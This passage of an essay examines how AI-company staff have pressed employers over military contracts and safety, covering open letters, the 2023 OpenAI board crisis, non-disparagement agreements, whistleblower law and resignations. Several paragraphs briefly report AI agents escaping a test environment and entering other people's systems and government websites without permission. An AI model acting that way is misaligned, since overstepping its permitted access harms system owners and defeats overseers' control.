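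Researchers can also put pressure on an institution that doesn't employ them. In April 2018, 50 people pledged to boycott all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean research institute, over fears that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with the arms company Hanwha Systems. KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons. The boycott succeeded quickly, but KAIST may have conceded little, because it may never have planned to build them.

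Campaigns against sales to US immigration agencies did worse. Staff at Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce wrote letters protesting these sales in 2018, and Belfield still listed the issue as unresolved in 2020. In early 2026, after federal officers killed two people, Turner found that Google was still selling cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security and had ignored a large petition from its staff.

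### Project Nimbus and the dismissals

No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign by technology workers and outside activists, wants Google and Amazon to abandon Project Nimbus, a 2021 deal worth $1.2 billion to supply cloud services to public bodies in Israel. Google says the work is not aimed at sensitive military uses, but Biddle (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the project gives Israel's military and top weapons manufacturers advanced AI tools.

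The Nimbus contract leaves the companies little room to meet the protesters' demands. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), neither company may shut down its services in Israel or deny them to particular government bodies. Google only had to let its Maven contract expire, but it would have to break the Nimbus contract to satisfy the campaigners.

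Google also treated the protesters more harshly, dismissing dozens of workers in April 2024 after sit-ins at its offices. Abdalla argues that successes like Dragonfly have become rarer partly because companies now retaliate more and sign contracts that they cannot cancel in response to pressure from workers. Sum and colleagues also describe firings and other retaliation as increasingly common. In Granovetter's terms, each dismissal raises the remaining workers' thresholds for joining a protest, because they have seen that protesters can be fired.

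### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The largest recent dispute began at Anthropic. Its contract with the Pentagon barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful use" instead. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" unless it agreed by 27 February.

The word "lawful" offers less protection than it seems to. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who say that US agencies can legally buy commercial data about citizens and have AI analyse it, which amounts to mass surveillance.

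Staff at Google and OpenAI expected the Pentagon to ask their employers for the same terms. In an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", they urged both companies to refuse. They argued that the Pentagon was using each company's fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand." The Center for AI Safety had tried to solve the same problem of common knowledge with its statement on extinction. The organisers, who did not work for any AI company, verified each signatory's employment and let people sign anonymously.

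The number of signatories grew quickly. By the evening of 26 February, more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI had signed, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that the total passed 450 around the Friday deadline and that roughly half of the signatories gave their names. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* gives 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI on 28 February. By 10 March the total was nearly 900, according to Nolan.

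The signers were a small fraction of each workforce. Axios puts Alphabet, Google's parent company, at nearly 200,000 employees and OpenAI at fewer than 10,000. By 28 February, about 0.3% of Alphabet's staff and at least 0.9% of OpenAI's had signed. But most of Alphabet's employees don't work on AI, so the share among its AI researchers was surely much higher.

After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the administration cancelled the company's government contracts and applied the supply-chain label, which it had previously used only for foreign companies. Anthropic sued, and more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting the company.

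Sam Altman told staff on the day of the deadline that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, according to Engadget. Hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the deal protected the same limits, but Nolan reported that it had apparently accepted terms that Anthropic had rejected. Employees protested, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman then apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Staff and customers probably both contributed to that partial retreat, and their effects can't be separated.

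### Google signs

Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to keep Google from accepting similar terms. He assumed the company would not care if 100 ordinary engineers quit, but might listen to a few people it could not replace. His main hope was Dean, who co-led work on Google's Gemini models and had signed a 2018 pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

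Google discouraged organising through its large internal channels, so Turner sought support privately. He posted about the dispute in a discussion channel, then privately contacted the more than 125 colleagues who responded with a heart symbol. Within a day or two, about 250 of them and their colleagues had signed a petition asking Dean to act.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal that Google could offer the Pentagon in place of unrestricted use. It included contract language and a seven-member review body, with two seats for the cloud division. The body could only advise, and could delay a deal by at most ten days. But if managers overruled it, they would have to disclose this to all AI employees in an annual report. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. Turner says they never gave him an assessment, while senior managers kept assuring him that Google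 wouldn't sign.

On Monday 27 April, more than 560 Google employees published a letter urging the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work, according to The Next Web. About 20 directors and vice-presidents signed it by name, IBTimes UK reported in *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google signed a deal for such work at four that afternoon, according to a source quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

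The Pentagon may now use Google's models for any lawful government purpose. The contract includes a line that the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that nobody could enforce that line. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock added that Google would have to remove any safeguard that blocked a lawful use. By early May about 1,000 people had signed the staff letter. Google replied in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military.

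Turner resigned and is not a neutral witness, but his account is a useful case study in bargaining power because he sought out an irreplaceable employee, whose threat to leave should have the most effect. He infers from the weak contract that Dean never made such a threat, so the campaign did not test whether one would have worked. Dean did leave Google by August, although Turner found no public evidence that the deal was the reason. By then his departure could not affect whether Google signed. A threat to resign has to come before the company decides, while it can still act to keep the employee.

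### From petitions to a union

After the deal, some staff in London decided that they needed more than another letter. News reports in May described a vote to unionise at Google DeepMind, but only existing members of the Communication Workers Union took part. Of those members, 98% backed the bid, according to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. They asked Google to recognise that union and another, Unite, for about 1,000 staff. Their demands were:

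- an end to the use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries
- the return of the old pledge on weapons and surveillance
- an independent body to oversee ethics
- a right for each employee to refuse a project on moral grounds

The campaigners also planned "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff leverage had never been very direct and had always come from making controversial projects more trouble than they were worth.

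Months of meetings about voluntary recognition produced no agreement. On 12 November the two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the UK body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Google would be legally bound by the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). A union official said that managers had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith throughout. Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that by 1 December supporters were preparing for a vote of 1,200 London staff.

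The move from a moral protest to a union fits a wider pattern. *Unlikely Organizers* (Tan, Luka and Mazo, 2025) found that when employees took part in social activism at a technology company, labour activism became more likely there six months to a year later. The paper suggests that professionals begin by wanting their work to benefit society, and that protesting together builds solidarity and brings them into conflict with managers, which leads them to organise as workers. One kind of activism need not cause the other, since some companies may have managers who provoke both. But if the paper's explanation is right, a failed petition can still leave staff better prepared for the next dispute.

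For people worried about catastrophic risk, the right to refuse is probably the most important of the DeepMind demands. Staff want it mainly for military work, but depending on the wording, an engineer could also use it to refuse work on a model she thought too dangerous to build. Unlike the AI Principles, a collective agreement also could not be rewritten by managers alone.

### Protests outside the offices

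A few protests have been directly about catastrophic risk. In September 2025 people went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and Google DeepMind's in London to demand that the companies stop racing to build more powerful AI. Both companies continued developing frontier models. The strikers were not employees and could not withhold labour, so their best hope was to influence the staff walking past. Nobody seems to have surveyed or interviewed the staff to find out whether the strikes affected them.

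### Why staff won in 2018 and lost in 2026

Protests are more likely to succeed when the company can easily reverse its decision. Maven was up for renewal, Dragonfly had not launched, and KAIST only had to make a statement, whereas the Nimbus contract has terms against withdrawal. But this can't explain the result in April 2026. Google had not yet signed the classified deal, so refusing it should have been even easier than leaving Maven.

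Press attention may explain more. Newspapers covered Maven heavily, and OpenAI faced a public backlash and a customer boycott before it agreed to renegotiate. Google's deal received less scrutiny. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the deal because the company had never clearly announced it, and that some had not heard of the letter either. The signatories published the letter only hours before Google signed, which left the public no time to react.

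Revenue is a less convincing explanation than it first appears. Sceptics about staff influence would expect workers to win when the company would lose little by giving way. Yet the Pentagon's agreements were worth up to $200 million each, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026), which is less than a tenth of 1% of Alphabet's annual revenue. Refusing the contract could have brought a heavier punishment, since the government had just cancelled Anthropic's contracts and tried to frighten away Anthropic's other customers. Turner had warned colleagues that Google's government business and its exposure to competition cases made it likely to give in.

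OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so Google's managers could argue that refusing would make little difference to what the military could do. The signatories of "We Will Not Be Divided" had tried to prevent this, but OpenAI signed its deal with the military within days of their letter.

Finally, Google had become less tolerant of dissent. Laura Nolan, who resigned from the company over Maven, told the journalist Beatrice Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder.

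All of these conditions changed between 2018 and 2026, so comparing the two disputes can't show which condition mattered most. Larger samples have other problems. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, draw on 25 collective actions in the US AI industry between 2010 and 2020. They argue that companies handle some reports of harm internally, and that workers turn to collective action when they and their managers disagree about what counts as harm or what to do about it. If so, a list of public protests leaves out the cases in which managers were easiest to persuade. It also leaves out protests too small for anyone to report.

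Anthropic was the one company that held out against the Pentagon, and it did so without a visible staff revolt. Its managers had chosen the limits themselves and accepted a heavy penalty for keeping them. Hundreds of employee signatures did not lead Google or OpenAI to do the same. Managers' existing beliefs may therefore matter more than the number of employees who protest.

Worried engineers will probably do best with demands like those of the Maven protest, such as postponing one release or letting outside evaluators test one model. A request to slow down all frontier development looks more like the 2026 dispute, because rivals could carry on. The government's position may also be decisive. In 2026 it punished a company for limiting the use of its AI, and staff at other companies could not make giving in to the government worse for their employers than refusing. The signatories of the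 July statement therefore had good reason to address the government instead of their employers.

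## Resignations, the OpenAI board crisis and whistleblowing

Employees who lose an argument about safety can still leave. Some have left to build AI more carefully elsewhere, and others to be free to warn the public. But the largest threat of mass resignation at a frontier company came in November 2023, when OpenAI's staff were defending their chief executive against a board whose duty was to the company's mission.

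### Leaving to build a rival

Dario Amodei and several colleagues quit OpenAI to form Anthropic in 2021, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Amodei hoped that Anthropic's example would make its rivals safer. They would compete with it for recruits, they could copy the safety techniques it published, and its public analyses of risk would help outsiders oversee the whole industry.

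Rivals seem to have followed Anthropic's example at least once. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and by May 2024 OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar ones. The British government was asking companies for such policies at the time, so Anthropic's example wasn't the only reason. Anthropic later weakened its commitments. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that it removed a pledge to halt development if it failed to control its models' risks.

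The case against Anthropic is that it added another strong competitor to the AI race. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that his strategy works best for the leading company "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic says it had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway.

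Karpf notes that by September 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI and made a profit for two quarters in a row. Earlier that year, Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei had essentially affirmed his commitment to racing, on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless.

Anthropic has almost certainly sped up AI progress somewhat, since it trains some of the strongest models and its rivals have to respond. It is much harder to say whether it has made the industry safer on balance. Without Anthropic, OpenAI would have had one fewer competitor and perhaps several more managers who worried about safety, but Google, Meta and the Chinese companies would still have been building AI. The answer depends largely on whether the practices Anthropic has spread will work on much more dangerous models, which nobody knows yet.

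### Five days in November

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI's business. The directors' duty was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefited humanity, even if that cost investors money. On Friday 17 November they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as the board's chairman.

On Monday the staff sent the board a letter calling the directors "incapable of overseeing" OpenAI, as quoted in Personnel Today, and warning that the signatories might leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary run by Altman and Brockman. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had assured them that there were jobs for everyone. About 500 people signed initially, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed,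 according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

The signatories included Mira Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reported that Ilya Sutskever also signed, although he had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. The three remaining directors resisted briefly, but by Wednesday they had agreed to reinstate Altman under a new board. Only one of them, Adam D'Angelo, kept a seat.

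The staff had rare bargaining power, because the board would have been left with 23 employees if everyone who signed had quit. They risked little because Microsoft had offered to hire them all. Signing also became safer as the count rose, and after the first 500 names, refusing may have been more awkward than signing. The 97% figure therefore probably overstates how many people felt strongly about Altman.

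Employees also had money at stake. When the board fired Altman, they were waiting to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, in a deal led by the investment firm Thrive Capital. The deal would have ended if the company had collapsed, and it went ahead after Altman returned. Nobody can tell from the signatures how many signers were thinking about their shares.

The letter was not a vote against safety. The directors had accused Altman of a lack of candour, not of recklessness with AI, and they explained so little that an employee who feared catastrophe could reasonably have thought they were incompetent. The staff also did not win alone, since OpenAI's investors were trying to bring Altman back too, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. But Microsoft's offer to Altman would have been a much weaker threat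 if his colleagues had been unwilling to follow him.

The crisis matters for AI safety because OpenAI's board was supposed to put humanity first. According to the staff letter, the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The staff presented this as an outrage, but a board with that duty must be prepared to sacrifice the company in some circumstances, or it has no real power to stop a dangerous project. OpenAI's directors had that power on paper, but employees would not accept its use, and it lasted only five days.

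Employees worried about safety have never tried anything comparable. About 3% of OpenAI's staff signed the July 2026 statement on pacing, and they did not threaten to leave or ask their employer for anything. The events of 2023 show that a frontier company's staff can overrule its board, but in that case nearly all of them agreed, a rich company guaranteed their jobs, and winning protected the value of their shares. A demand for slower development would probably lack all of these advantages.

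### The end of the Superalignment team

Sutskever also led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which he and Jan Leike had started in July 2023 to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that July.

Both men left in May 2024. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI, but Leike accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products" and said his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed.

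The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company's total later grew tenfold, it could keep the promise with only 2% of the new total.

After their departures, OpenAI dissolved the team rather than giving it more resources, according to Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly*. Later that month the company announced a new Safety and Security Committee, which may not have been much of a concession to its critics. VentureBeat noted that many of the committee's members came from OpenAI's own board, and that the company announced it alongside the news that it had begun training its next frontier model.

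Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and continued his research there, while Sutskever founded the company Safe Superintelligence. As in 2021, people who left OpenAI over safety or after disputes with its leaders strengthened its competitors.

### The price of speaking

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. His departure attracted little notice at first, but it had the clearest effect of any in this period because he refused to sign a document.

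OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which employees would normally keep after leaving once it had vested. But OpenAI asked people who left to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, which was often worth millions of dollars. The agreement also forbade signatories to reveal that it existed, so outsiders could easily have assumed that former employees rarely criticised OpenAI because they had no complaints.

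Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Most people presumably signed. The journalist Kelsey Piper found two cases in which people had only seven days to decide. An employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

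Piper published the terms in Vox on 17 May 2024. According to *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. He said he was "genuinely embarrassed". Piper then obtained documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company the power to take equity back. He may have signed them without reading closely, but they made his claim not to have known about the provision harder to believe.

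Within a week of the first story, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their equity or enforce their promises not to criticise it. This is unusually good evidence that exposure caused the change, because the company had the policy in writing and reversed it within days of a few people making it public. Conceding was easy because it required no change to any model or product. Every current employee had also just learned that the company might threaten their equity too, so keeping the policy could have harmed the company.

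The silence did not end at once. One former employee whom OpenAI had released still thought it necessary to ask the company's permission before mentioning that the agreement had existed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* noted that the agreements had bound hundreds of people, few of whom had publicly confirmed their release. It proposed a remedy modelled on "warrant canaries". A company may be barred from disclosing that it has received a secret court order, but it can state beforehand that it has never received one and delete the statement if it does. Former employees could similarly announce that they were free to criticise OpenAI, and the public would know that the others might be silent because they were still bound.

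Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms, mostly in severance agreements, though it said it had never tied them to vested equity. The resignation that helped change OpenAI's rules also helped change Anthropic's. After the scandal at OpenAI, Anthropic began removing the terms and told people who had signed them that they could say they had.

### A right to warn

Eleven current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, and two from Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. They argued that the companies knew much more than anyone else about the dangers of their systems but had only weak duties to share that information. They said that confidentiality agreements stopped employees from telling the public, and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help much because it mostly protects people who report crimes, and building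 a dangerous model might be legal.

They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let current and former employees discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
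4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth is the most demanding. A company has good reasons to keep some safety information secret, since a detailed account of how its model helps to make a pathogen could be dangerous. The signatories accepted that employees should first use an internal process if a good one existed, and should not release more than necessary. That leaves open who decides that the process has failed, and an employee and a manager would often disagree.

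Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signatories accused the companies of recklessness without offering many details. The objection is understandable, since readers could not judge a danger that nobody described, but the signatories were complaining that they could not safely describe it. The list of names supports them, since all four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, and the only current employee of any company to give a name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

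### From promises to law

A company can withdraw a promise to its staff at any time, so employees also looked to legislators. In 2024, some of them supported California's SB 1047, which included whistleblower protections. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill mainly because he thought it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their use was. He raised no similar objection to the whistleblower protections, and a year later he signed SB 53, which also included them.

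SB 53 protects only employees of frontier developers whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to California's attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell the person who made a report what they are doing about it. This meets part of the second request in the "Right to Warn" letter, but the law does not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper.

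Federal proposals go further. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered almost the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass.

| Law or proposal | People it protects | What they may report |
|---|---|---|
| Most state whistleblower laws | Employees in general | Violations of the law |
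| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety staff at frontier developers | A serious danger from a catastrophic risk (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage), or a breach of SB 53 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed | AI company employees | A "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a violation of the law |
| Defence bill amendment, proposed | AI company employees and contractors | Nearly the same as the bill above |

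The differences would have mattered before OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026. If an engineer had noticed in June that the environment was insecure and told a regulator, most state laws would not have protected her, because no law clearly forbade running an insecure test environment. SB 53 might have protected her, but only if safety was part of her job and she could reasonably claim that the flaw risked a catastrophe or breached the act. When the agents escaped, they hurt nobody and did very little economic damage. She would have had a better claim under Grassley's wording, because a danger can be substantial and specific without threatening 50 lives.

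Sayidali and colleagues, who want Congress to strengthen the proposals, say federal employees have had the same broad standard for decades, in reply to the concern that it would turn every technical disagreement into a legal case. The bills also require the employee's belief to be reasonable. They would stop companies from using employment contracts to force disputes into private arbitration, where the warnings would stay out of public view.

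Congress had not passed any of these proposals by late August 2026, though the defence bill gave Grassley's text its best chance of a vote. The following month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Sayidali and colleagues note that the US strengthened protection for whistleblowers in finance only after the collapse of Enron and the crash of 2008, and they hope that protection for AI whistleblowers will not have to wait for a disaster.

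Even under a good law, an employee would still have to prove why she lost her job. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denied the accusation. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, so a colleague with a concern might reasonably stay quiet.

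### Departures in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees also took their complaints to court, filing a brief in the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused the company of betraying its non-profit mission. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said he had lied to staff about his involvement in OpenAI's practices. The following month OpenAI said that its non-profit would keep control of the business after all, crediting discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general had leverage because they could block OpenAI's plans, and the former employees may have strengthened their case.

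In June two watchdog groups published "The OpenAI Files", a collection of legal documents, news reports and insider accounts, and called for reforms to OpenAI's leadership and oversight. Nolan (2025) described it as tracking problems with the company's governance and safety culture. Such a collection can keep a departing employee's evidence in circulation after news coverage fades, though it is hard to identify a decision that this one changed.

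Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly resigned within about a week of each other in February 2026, according to *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026). Neither company is known to have changed its plans as a result.

Jacob Coxon resigned in September, aged 27, after three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His seven posts on X reached more than 100 million people overnight. Within days they had 169 million views, which paddo calculates was 28 times as many as Leike's resignation had received.

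Coxon, who like Leike had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, criticized both companies. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He concluded that Anthropic, though careful, had the same basic problem as OpenAI.

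Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, saw this internal support as the main difference from earlier resignations.

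The support made the warning harder to dismiss. Anthropic could have described Coxon as a disgruntled young researcher who did not know its plans, but it could hardly say that about the head of its own alignment team. The timing also helped, because companies had disclosed over the summer that their agents had broken into other people's systems, so readers in September had recent examples of what Coxon feared.

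*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk rose sharply afterwards, although the chief executives' calls for a slowdown also contributed. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the warning and promised a bill to pause AI development. President Trump called safety warnings a "hoax" and signed the White House accord later that month.

The companies' own decisions are harder to credit to Coxon. His resignation may have hastened Amodei's first essay on pacing. On the day the essay appeared, Altman said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September, and three days later it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. These were much larger steps than anything OpenAI did when Leike left. But the company had just learned that its agents had entered US government websites without permission,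 which would have alarmed its managers even if Coxon had stayed.

### The case for staying

A serious objection to resigning is that it leaves decisions to the people who stay. A company could become steadily less cautious as each departure removes someone who argued for caution and makes the next worried employee feel more alone. OpenAI lost Anthropic's founders in 2021 and the leaders of its Superalignment team in 2024. If Anthropic's founders had stayed, the board might have found more allies among senior staff in November 2023.

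How much a company loses when someone resigns depends on their job. Coxon trained models at Anthropic, so the company lost someone who was making its AI more powerful, but it could probably replace him. OpenAI closed the safety team Leike ran. He continued his research at Anthropic, but he no longer had influence over OpenAI's models. If the most dangerous system eventually comes from a company that worried researchers have left, their work elsewhere may not help much.

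OpenAI's July 2026 breach is some evidence that this has already happened, since Amodei says that incidents at other companies were less severe. But one bad accident is a weak basis for blaming a company's hiring and departures. Anthropic, where many worried researchers went, had also disclosed four incidents by September in which Claude reached outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

Staying also helps only if managers listen. According to a New York Times report of 29 September, summarised by Lau and colleagues, some OpenAI employees had warned that the company supervised its model tests too loosely, and executives dismissed their concerns to avoid delaying releases. Those employees had done what critics of resignation recommend by staying and raising the problem internally, but the releases went ahead.

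Anthropic presents a different difficulty. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If he is right, another worried researcher at the company adds little, because its decision-makers already agree about the danger. She might do more good by leaving and pressing for a law that binds every company. An equally worried researcher at OpenAI may have more people to persuade, but may also find it harder to get them to listen.

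People who leave and people who stay can help each other, which makes the choice between the two less stark. Coxon, who no longer had a job to lose, drew the attention. Hubinger and Marks could confirm his account and go back to work on alignment the next day because Anthropic tolerated public criticism from its senior staff. Four signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter did not trust OpenAI to do the same, and anonymous support from a colleague gives the public much less reason to believe a warning.

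## Studies of pay, careers and pressure at work

Only a tiny minority of staff at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly resigned over safety, and many colleagues who shared some of their worries stayed. Social scientists have studied what technology workers do when they have an ethical concern and what stops them from acting on it, but almost none of this research is about catastrophic risk.

Most of the evidence comes from four studies. In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software engineers about their ethical concerns over software they had worked on. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed people whose job was to promote ethics inside technology companies. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2026), Smith, Luka and colleagues studied product managers, who set priorities for the engineers and designers building a product. In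 *A New Digital Divide?* (2025), Miklian and Hoelscher surveyed developers in and around Silicon Valley.

| Study | Participants | Recruitment | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widder and colleagues | 115 survey respondents in 2022, of whom 21 gave interviews | Open calls on social media, message boards and a programming blog, and at a meetup | Any ethical concern; most often military work, privacy, advertising and surveillance |
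| Ali and colleagues | 25 interviewees, mostly ethics staff | Direct messages to over 150 people, and referrals | Fairness and other harms of AI products |
| Smith and colleagues | 25 interviewees and 303 survey respondents | A technology company's call for volunteers, referrals and a paid online panel | Responsible use of generative AI |
| Miklian and Hoelscher | 421 developers in mid-2024 | A survey firm, by smartphone | Effects on democracy and civil liberties |

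None of these studies used a random sample, and few of the participants resemble an engineer at a frontier company. Only one of Widder's interviewees worked for a very large technology company at the time. Smith and colleagues, funded by Google, accepted anyone in product management who used generative AI at work, even if only a chatbot. Many of the people Ali and colleagues approached declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements, so the staff under the tightest restrictions are probably missing.

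The survey by Miklian and Hoelscher shows the gap between concern and action most clearly. Over half of the developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Yet when asked hypothetically what they would do under pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a security feature that could be used to watch citizens, 74% said they would build it. The other 26% said they would refuse or raise the matter with someone more senior. Some of the 74% may have thought such a feature justified, and some of the 26% may have been too embarrassed to admit that they would comply. Miklian and Hoelscher suggest that people comply because of pressure at work, a sense of duty or a belief that someone else would do it anyway, but they did not ask respondents for their reasons.

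### How much the request would cost the company

Widder and colleagues found that an engineer's chances of getting a concern addressed depended heavily on how much of the business it called into question. One interviewee noticed an error in safety software for construction cranes, and his company eagerly investigated and fixed it. On another project, the same engineer objected to a feature that rounded off the coordinates of houses and would have wrongly denied some owners flood insurance. He proposed a simple fix, but the client told him she did not care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. A second interviewee, who worked for a payday lender, thought the whole business was wrong but never said so because he expected the founders to reply, "Alright, leave, I guess."

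At a frontier company, reporting an insecure test environment is like reporting the crane error, because managers also want the environment to work. Asking to postpone a release threatens a product. Asking the company to stop building stronger models is closer to asking a payday lender to stop lending. If the pattern carries over, an engineer could often get the test environment fixed but almost never persuade the company to stop building stronger models, however good her arguments.

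A firm refusal can work when the request is modest. One engineer refused to rush out a hospital software update that might endanger patients, and told his manager to fire him or write him up. The managers backed down and reconsidered whether they needed the update.

### Salary and shares

Engineers in Widder's study often named money as the reason they could or could not act. Some could not because they had families to support. Others could because they had savings or, in one case, life insurance money inherited from a father. In IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), the founder of a tax software company said people will look away from "a lot of things" for a seven-figure salary. These are people's own explanations, and none of the four studies measured whether better-paid engineers raise fewer concerns.

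Frontier companies pay partly in shares that vest, meaning employees receive them in stages and lose any unvested shares if they leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer joined a year ago on a salary of $400,000, with $4 million of shares vesting evenly over four years. The share price has since tripled, so her vested shares are worth $3 million and her unvested shares $9 million. A non-profit offers her a job at $200,000.

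| Over the next three years | If she stays | If she leaves now |
|---|---|---|
| Shares she already owns | $3 million | $3 million |
| Shares still to vest | $9 million | $0 |
| Salary | $1.2 million | $0.6 million |
| Total | $13.2 million | $3.6 million |

Leaving would cost her $9.6 million before tax if the share price stays where it is. It would have cost $3.6 million had the price never risen, so the company's success has made it nearly three times as expensive for her to leave on principle.

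The shares also give her reasons to keep quiet. If she thinks criticising the company in public would raise her chance of dismissal by five percentage points, and she would take the non-profit job if dismissed, speaking up has an expected cost of $480,000, more than a year's salary. If she persuades the company to slow down and its share price falls by 10%, she loses $1.2 million even if nobody punishes her.

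Each year she waits, she would forfeit $3.2 million less in unvested shares by leaving, so she can always tell herself that next year would be a better time to go. The company can keep that amount from falling by granting her new shares. But a rival might replace everything she would forfeit, in which case moving there could cost her nothing. Unvested shares are therefore a much stronger reason to stay in the industry than to stay at one company, which fits the tendency of worried OpenAI researchers to move to Anthropic.

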